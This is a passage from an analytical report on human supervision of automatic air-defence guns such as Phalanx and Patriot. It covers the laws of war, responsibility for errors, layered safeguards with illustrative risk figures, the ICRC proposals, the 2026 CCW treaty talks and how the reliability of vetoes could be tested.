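The Army normally requires a person to approve each Patriot shot, so someone probably chose to launch here, rather than failing to veto an automatic launch. This suggests that the decision to launch can matter more than the ability to stop a launch. The battery's location mattered too. Article 58 requires parties to avoid, to the maximum extent feasible, putting military objectives near densely populated areas, but Bahrain is so small and crowded that it may not be possible to put a battery very far from them.

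### Can a veto satisfy the duty to suspend an attack?

The case for supervision starts with a comparison to artillery, which is lawful even though nobody can cancel a shell once it is fired. A supervised gun gives people an extra chance to correct a mistake. The ICRC notes that crews of close-in guns and vehicle protection systems can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary, and treats this as one way militaries already make it easier to comply with the law. It adds that such measures do not resolve every concern.

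The objection is that Article 57 requires people to suspend an unlawful attack, which a supervisor cannot do without enough time to react. The duty also arises only when the problem "becomes apparent", which leaves a loophole. If the display shows only the weapon's own data, a mistake may never become apparent, so the supervisor would have no duty to suspend the attack. A commander could then satisfy the rule most easily by telling the supervisor as little as possible. The duty to verify targets closes much of this loophole, but it falls on whoever plans or decides on the attack and must be met earlier.

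The comparison with artillery is also imperfect, because a gunner normally aims at a chosen target, while the person who activates an automatic gun does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The veto partly compensates for this. If nobody can use the veto, the decision to activate the gun is the only human safeguard against indiscriminate effects.

How long a supervisor has to suspend an attack depends on when the attack begins, and the ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this. If it begins when the gun selects a target, the supervisor may have only seconds. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon. On that view, a supervisor who learns at 2:20 p.m. that a medical helicopter will arrive at 2:40 has 20 minutes to suspend the attack by taking the gun out of automatic mode, which is far more realistic than vetoing a shot at the helicopter.

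Under the same reading, commanders must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. Taken literally, this requirement looks too strict, since no weapon is free of error and the protocol requires only what is feasible. But a commander who has considered the likely mistakes is in a much stronger legal position than one who relies on the supervisor to catch them.

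The US government holds that the law of war binds people, not weapons, so a gun does not have to judge proportionality as long as people use it only where they can expect lawful results. Directive 3000.09 follows this approach by placing the legal duties on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon. The ICRC agrees that people must make the legal judgements, but disagrees with the US about how tightly states must restrict the weapon for those judgements to be possible.

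Human Rights Watch thinks judgement is not enough without control, which it says covers "both the mental judgment and the physical act" needed to prevent harm. It criticised the Pentagon for deleting several references to "control" in 2023. An unnamed official replied that the word had caused confusion about how control differed from judgement. The distinction is useful for supervised guns because someone who recognises an airliner one second too late has exercised judgement but has no control over the shot.

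Lawyers with military backgrounds are divided as well. In *Out of the loop* (2013), Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the law was never meant to ensure a "fair fight", and that autonomous weapons should be judged by whether they comply with existing rules. They do not think a weapon is unlawful merely because no person controls each engagement. Geoffrey Corn, a retired US Army lawyer, is more worried about relying on the existing system. In a 2016 book chapter, he argued that commanders in the field will control less of what autonomous weapons do, so the main effort to ensure compliance has to move to development and procurement.

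Corn's point seems especially strong for close-in guns. The engineers who set the gun's threat criteria and the captain who turns on automatic mode have days or hours to think about airliners, while the supervisor may have five seconds. A veto can help meet the duty to suspend an attack when there is time to use it, but it can't make up for activating the gun in the wrong place.

### Who is responsible when the weapon errs?

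More than one party can be responsible for the same engagement. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) treats the responsibility of states and individuals separately from the rules on weapons. This makes sense, because a user can be at fault even when the weapon is lawful.

A supervisor who misses an unusual track is unlikely to have committed a war crime. Under Article 85 of the protocol, launching an indiscriminate attack is a grave breach only if the person acts wilfully and knows that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Carelessness is more likely to lead to military discipline. The consequences would be much more serious for a supervisor who knew the target was an airliner, had time to stop the gun and chose not to.

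The commander who activated the weapon will often bear more responsibility than the supervisor, particularly for a mistake that was easy to predict. If the attack begins at activation, the commander launched it. The commander also decides, or should know, how many weapons the supervisor is watching and what information the supervisor has. If the commander left the supervisor no realistic chance to intervene, it would be a poor defence to say that the supervisor could have done so.

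Under Article 91, the state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations. An injured family does not have to identify a guilty operator, but there must still have been a violation, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. States sometimes pay without admitting legal responsibility, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655.

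This leaves a gap in responsibility when a weapon kills civilians even though everyone involved acted reasonably. Critics of autonomous weapons see that gap as a reason to restrict them. Ordinary weapons create the same gap, but automation could widen it by spreading the decision among programmers, testers, commanders and supervisors, each of whom can blame somebody else.

The Department of Defense tries to prevent this through its AI principles, under which personnel remain responsible for the "development, deployment, and use" of AI capabilities. This wording usefully includes people far from the battlefield, but it does not specify how to divide responsibility among them. The principles also cover only AI, so an older gun that runs on simple fixed rules would instead fall under the directive's general duty of care.

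### Blaming the nearest operator

Even if the law divides responsibility fairly, the public and the military may not. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the human operator closest to an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the accidents at Three Mile Island and on Air France Flight 447. Confusing instruments or automation contributed to both, but much of the attention went to the operators' errors.

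A supervised weapon could easily produce the same result. A weapon counts as supervised only if an operator can intervene, so after an accident people would naturally ask why the operator didn't. Suppose a gun fires at a business jet after showing the supervisor a missile symbol for four seconds. An official could truthfully say that a trained person was supervising the gun and did not stop it, and many people would conclude that the supervisor had failed.

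One reply is that investigators often look further up the chain of command. The British board that examined the Tornado's loss looked well beyond the crew, and the Navy blamed the Gettysburg's commanding officer. But the Army board in the 2003 F/A-18 case wanted to reprimand the tactical director.

Operators also sometimes deserve part of the blame. The crew of the Vincennes had several minutes to decide and a civilian transponder code to consider, and treating them as victims of their equipment would ignore their errors. If supervisors could never be at fault, they would have less reason to stay alert. Elish's argument is therefore most persuasive for very short engagements and weaker for long ones, where the operator had good information and authority to act. A fair investigation would establish how many seconds the supervisor had and what was on the screen before deciding whether they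 should have used the veto.

Outsiders can rarely check this. After the explosion in Mahazza, Central Command dismissed reports of a failed Patriot as a lie, and Bahrain would not disclose whose forces had fired it. Dawn reported that several people declined to talk to Reuters for fear of reprisals, and Human Rights Watch documented arrests of people who had posted videos of attacks. The two governments publicly blamed the drone, not an operator.

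## Which other limits prevent harm, and what does supervision add to them?

The supervisor is the last of several safeguards against a wrongful engagement. Engineers, commanders and air traffic authorities put most of the others in place hours or years before an attack, when they have time to think. Most of those safeguards keep working when the supervisor is distracted.

### Limits that come before the shot

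**Target and speed thresholds** stop a gun from treating most objects as threats. For example, a gun set to ignore anything slower than 150 metres a second would exclude birds, helicopters and light aircraft, but not an airliner at cruising speed. Thresholds typically fail when a harmless object has the same measurable features as a threat. In 2003, the British Tornado met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile because they were so broad. Drones make this problem worse, because a gun that has to stop a drone flying at 50 metres a second needs a much lower speed threshold, which would no longer exclude helicopters.

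A firing sector is the arc in which a gun may shoot. The crew or the software blocks fire in other directions, such as towards the ship's own mast or a town. Sectors have an advantage over thresholds because they don't depend on identifying anything. A gun that cannot fire towards an airport cannot hit a plane landing there, even if its software misidentifies the plane. If friendly aircraft were spread evenly around a base, blocking a quarter of the circle would remove about a quarter of the risk to them, along with a quarter of the gun's coverage. Sectors fail when things move into them. When ships sail in formation, for example, an arc that was clear may contain a frigate ten minutes later. Rounds also fly on past the target, and in the Phalanx accidents of 1989 and 1991 they hit another ship.

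Authorities can also close the airspace around a base, or keep friendly aircraft to agreed corridors, heights and times. This leaves fewer harmless objects that the gun could misclassify. It fails when aircraft depart from the plan, when nobody tells the battery about a change, or when the closed area is too small. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone up to 32,000 feet, but Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was flying at 33,000 feet when a missile destroyed it.

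"Identification, friend or foe" equipment can block a shot at a friendly aircraft before anyone has to act, so it can be faster than any supervisor. But a fault in the equipment can make a friendly aircraft look hostile.

**Activation only under threat** reduces the time in which a mistake can happen. If a gun is in automatic mode for two hours a month, that is 0.3% of a 30-day month. The risk probably falls by much less than this suggests, because friendly fighters take off to meet the same attack and return while the guns are still on. There is also a risk that a gun will be on standby when a missile arrives, as on the USS Stark.

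Self-destructing rounds limit where missed shots come down, though fragments and the occasional dud still fall. The self-destruct feature doesn't protect an aircraft that the gun hits.

Finally, a crew can keep the gun set by default to fire only after a person approves, so that inattention is likely to let a missile through rather than destroy an airliner. This fails when people approve shots out of habit, or approve a necessary shot too late.

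### Multiplying the layers

A rough calculation shows how much the supervisor adds. Each time a crew switches the gun to automatic mode:

*risk of a wrongful engagement = chance that a non-target is in the zone × chance that the gun misclassifies it × chance that nobody vetoes the engagement*

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a non-target is in the zone 2% of the time, the gun misclassifies it 1% of the time, and the supervisor misses half of those mistakes. The risk of the gun firing on a non-target is then 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000.

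| Case | Non-target in zone | Misclassified | Not vetoed | Risk per activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervisor sees only the same faulty track | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.95 | About 1 in 5,300 |
| No supervisor | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Half as many missed vetoes | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Non-targets present half as often | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 in 20,000 |
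| Non-targets present half as often, and supervisor sees the same faulty track | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | About 1 in 10,500 |

A supervisor with independent information halves the risk. A supervisor who sees only the faulty track removes just 5% of it, which leaves the risk nearly double its starting level. For a fleet that switches its guns to automatic 2,000 times a year, that increase means one wrongful engagement about every two and a half years instead of every five.

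Halving the presence of non-targets prevents as much harm as halving the missed vetoes, and it is often easier. A commander might do it by moving a flight corridor or blocking part of the gun's arc. Halving missed vetoes requires supervisors who can catch three mistakes in four, within seconds, without also stopping many more real defences. But some commanders can't do much about the traffic. The supervisor matters more at a base that shares its runway with a civilian airport, because non-targets are in the zone all day.

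Multiplying the three averages gives the right answer only if the layers fail independently, and a broken data link can cause errors by both the gun and the supervisor. Suppose conditions are normal in 90% of activations, with a 0.5% chance of misclassification and a 45% chance of a missed veto. In the other 10%, a shared fault raises those chances to 5.5% and 95%. The averages are still 1% and 50%, so a planner who multiplied them would again get 1 in 10,000. The true risk is about 1 in 6,900, and 72% of the wrongful engagements happen in the 10% of activations with the fault. The USS Gettysburg's crew faced this kind of problem in 2024, when several of its information sources failed together.

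The formula also leaves out debris and stray rounds, for which the firing sector matters far more than the veto.

### What does approval cost?

Requiring a person to approve each target causes missed intercepts, and the number missed depends on how many threats arrive within the time available.

Phalanx has about 18 seconds between prioritising a missile flying at 300 metres a second and opening fire, based on the distances NavWeaps gives. If each approval takes nine seconds, as the decision over Kosovo did, the operator can approve shots at two missiles in that time, so approval doesn't delay the gun. If six missiles approach together, the operator approves a shot at the third when it is about 1 km away, and the last three arrive before anyone has approved a shot at them. In automatic mode the gun could try to engage all six, though it might well run out of time.

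The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a specific group of targets, so a formation of twenty drones could need one decision instead of twenty. "All drones" would be too broad, because the Department of Defense directive excludes general classes of target. Group approval becomes harder to apply when the group breaks up. Just Security describes a swarm sent against a tank formation that has scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and says it is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the individual tanks. Drones can scatter within seconds, and a gun that kept searching for the missing ones might detect something else.

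Whether approval is worth the intercepts it loses also depends on how many threats arrive at once. Suppose approval stops 80% of wrongful engagements and a veto stops 50%. Suppose too that waiting for approval loses 3% of real intercepts when threats arrive one at a time, and 45% in a saturation attack (nine drones of twenty, as in the earlier example). The table shows the results for 1,000 targets that the weapon selects. It leaves out real defences that a mistaken veto would interrupt.

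| Situation | Extra wrongful engagements prevented | Real intercepts lost | How much worse a wrongful engagement must be than a missed intercept to justify approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded sky (50 wrong selections), single threats | 15 | 29 | About 2 times |
| Crowded sky, saturation attack | 15 | 428 | Nearly 30 times |
| Empty sky (1 wrong selection), single threats | 0.3 | 30 | 100 times |

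Shooting down an airliner is probably more than twice as bad as letting one small drone through, so requiring human approval is easy to justify when those are the risks. It is much harder to justify on a lone ship under missile attack, where a missed intercept could kill dozens of sailors.

Approval may not stop as many more mistakes as assumed. People approved the shots at Iran Air Flight 655 and the Super Hornets, and apparently at the Tornado too. If approval stopped only 60% of mistakes, the first ratio would rise from 2 to nearly 6. Approval would still be worth requiring near an airport when drones come one at a time, but by a smaller margin.

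The common compromise, which requires human approval by default and reserves automatic mode for emergencies, seems sensible, but it relies on someone changing the settings under pressure. This went fatally wrong in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003.

### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross treats supervision as one restriction among several. In May 2021 it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would permit the rest under limits on the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, such as allowing them only where no civilians are present. It also wanted people to be able to supervise the weapon effectively, and to intervene and switch it off in time.

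A ship's gun firing at missiles over open sea could meet all of these limits, so the Red Cross's position would restrict such guns without banning them. The land version is a harder case because, although its targets are suitable, civilians are often near a base. The limit on situations would then weigh against using the gun, even with a supervisor present.

The International Committee of the Red Cross repeated the core of this position in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written in August for treaty talks in Geneva. It proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. All other autonomous weapons could engage only "military objectives by nature". The paper lists missiles, tanks, military radars and warships in this category.

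That restriction exists because some objects are military only temporarily. The paper's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon might strike the bus after the change, whereas a missile remains a military object. The restriction protects civilians without requiring anyone to notice a mistake in time.

The restriction could cause problems for counter-drone guns, however. A missile is military by nature, but an off-the-shelf quadcopter carrying a grenade is arguably military only because of how someone is using it, and civilians may be flying the same model nearby. Under a strict reading, the proposal would stop a gun from automatically engaging many of the small drones that armies now most want to shoot down. States could solve this by adding an exception for drones that are attacking, but then a person or software would have to determine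 what counts as an attack.

### The treaty talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons for years. The group's 2023 report, covered in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, already favoured training for operators and limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations.

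The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) followed with a detailed draft, its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Its description covers any weapon that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator taking part in those steps. A supervised gun in automatic mode fits that description, and the draft has no exemption for local defence. But it leaves open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which a government with many ship guns could use to seek an exemption.

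The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to provide it. States should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. They should also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters.

The limit on the number of engagements is especially useful for a fast gun. If the gun had to stop after two engagements and wait for a person, a supervisor too slow to prevent the first mistake could still prevent a third. A saturation attack could reach the limit in seconds, so a navy would want a higher limit at sea than an army would near a town.

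The draft was weaker on the veto. Under one clause, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A weapon that switched itself off after ten minutes could satisfy that clause even if nobody was watching it. Under another clause, states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but the draft set no test for whether they had done so.

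The text changed considerably before the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In August, the Red Cross had complained that the July version no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. The day before adoption, the chair removed a paragraph, explaining that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the United Nations' transcript of the exchange, also records Austria's regret at losing the paragraph's provisions on manufacturing.

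A week later, the chair presented the report at a preparatory meeting, called it "a monumental result" and said it included a requirement for control and human judgement (transcript, United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria said at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report didn't reflect all the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

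Governments also disagree about what the human role requires. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide its forms and methods. Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control", according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye's reading fits supervised defensive weapons, since a person watching a gun does not directly control each shot, but it would fit unsupervised weapons almost as well.

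The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers. The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law is enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

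The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate. Both reactions are understandable, since a mandate to draft a text goes further than more discussion but puts off the question that has divided governments for over a decade. For now, crews of supervised guns have no new international limits, and any limits they follow come from existing law and their own military's rules.

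### Bode and Watts on air defence

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts draw a much less reassuring lesson from defensive weapons in *Meaning-less Human Control*, their 2021 study of air defence systems in service and several of the accidents already described. They argue that these weapons, which diplomats often set aside as old and uncontroversial, deserve attention because decades of use have shaped what militaries regard as an acceptable human role.

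According to the study, each step towards automation seemed reasonable, but together these steps turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors of machines too fast and complex to question. If governments treat that arrangement as a model of adequate control, they may set a low standard for every later autonomous weapon. The study recommends that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of trusting it too readily.

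These conditions fit the accident record well. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider picture, and the director in the F/A-18 case did not understand what the launchers would do. The study is less convincing as a judgement of air defence in general, because accidents do not show how often operators succeed. A close-in gun over empty sea may also be safe enough with a supervisor who meets none of the three conditions, because its other limits prevent most of the harm.

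Bode and Watts disagree with the Red Cross less than they appear to. A government could accept the Red Cross's limits on targets and places and still learn from Bode and Watts not to count the human operator as a further safeguard without evidence.

### What would show that supervision works?

The most direct evidence would be the rate at which crews successfully veto planted errors in drills. If a crew stops all five planted errors, testers can be 95% confident that it catches more than half. To show with the same confidence that it misses no more than 5%, they would need about 59 planted errors with no misses.

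The planted errors also have to cover difficult conditions. In the calculation with a shared fault, a tester who tested each condition as often as it normally occurs would measure a 50% miss rate, but supervisors would miss about 72% of the gun's mistakes, because it made most of them when the fault was present. Testers should therefore report results separately for normal conditions, full load and degraded equipment. With 59 planted errors for each of the three, they need 177. If only one engagement in twenty is a planted error, so that crews don't come to expect them, the programme needs 3,540 simulated engagements. That is a lot of simulator time, but a navy could spread it over many crews and a couple of years.

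Testers should also time each intervention while the crew handles as many tracks and radio calls as it would in a real attack. They need to know the share of vetoes that crews complete before the first round, not just the average time. If a gun leaves eight seconds for a veto and crews take six on average, a quarter of the vetoes might still come too late.

Simulations can't show everything, so militaries would also need logs from real use. A good log would record what the supervisor could see, when the weapon chose its target and when anyone intervened. Near misses matter as much as accidents, and the Senate's draft defence bill would have provided for collecting data on them. The December 2025 treaty draft was narrower. It required states to investigate and report only incidents that may involve violations of the law of war, which would leave out most successful vetoes.

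No military seems to have published a veto success rate for Phalanx, Patriot or Aegis, or the time crews need under full load. The published experiments on automation bias tested cadets, soldiers or the public on other tasks. Some militaries may well have better figures but keep them secret, because an enemy could learn from a precise account of when crews fail.

The Department of Defense directive sets no measure of successful vetoes, but one of its technical rules is relevant to supervision. Tests after a software change must identify any new operating states, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. A thorough test of that kind might have shown the Army before 2003 that switching a launcher from standby to ready could also fire it.

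The Pentagon's test office, under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, decides when those further tests are necessary. It also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and approves operational test plans for major programmes and any others on its oversight list. A small counter-drone gun may not be in either group. In that case, the service that wants it still has to test it, but the office does not have to approve the test plan.

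According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would have made the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy, in the same year that the budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If the office could now examine thirty programmes closely, each at the same cost, it could examine ten after the cut. It might protect its work on autonomous weapons by dropping other work. But tests of supervision are slow, need trained crews and may produce embarrassing results, so a short-staffed office could easily leave them to the services.
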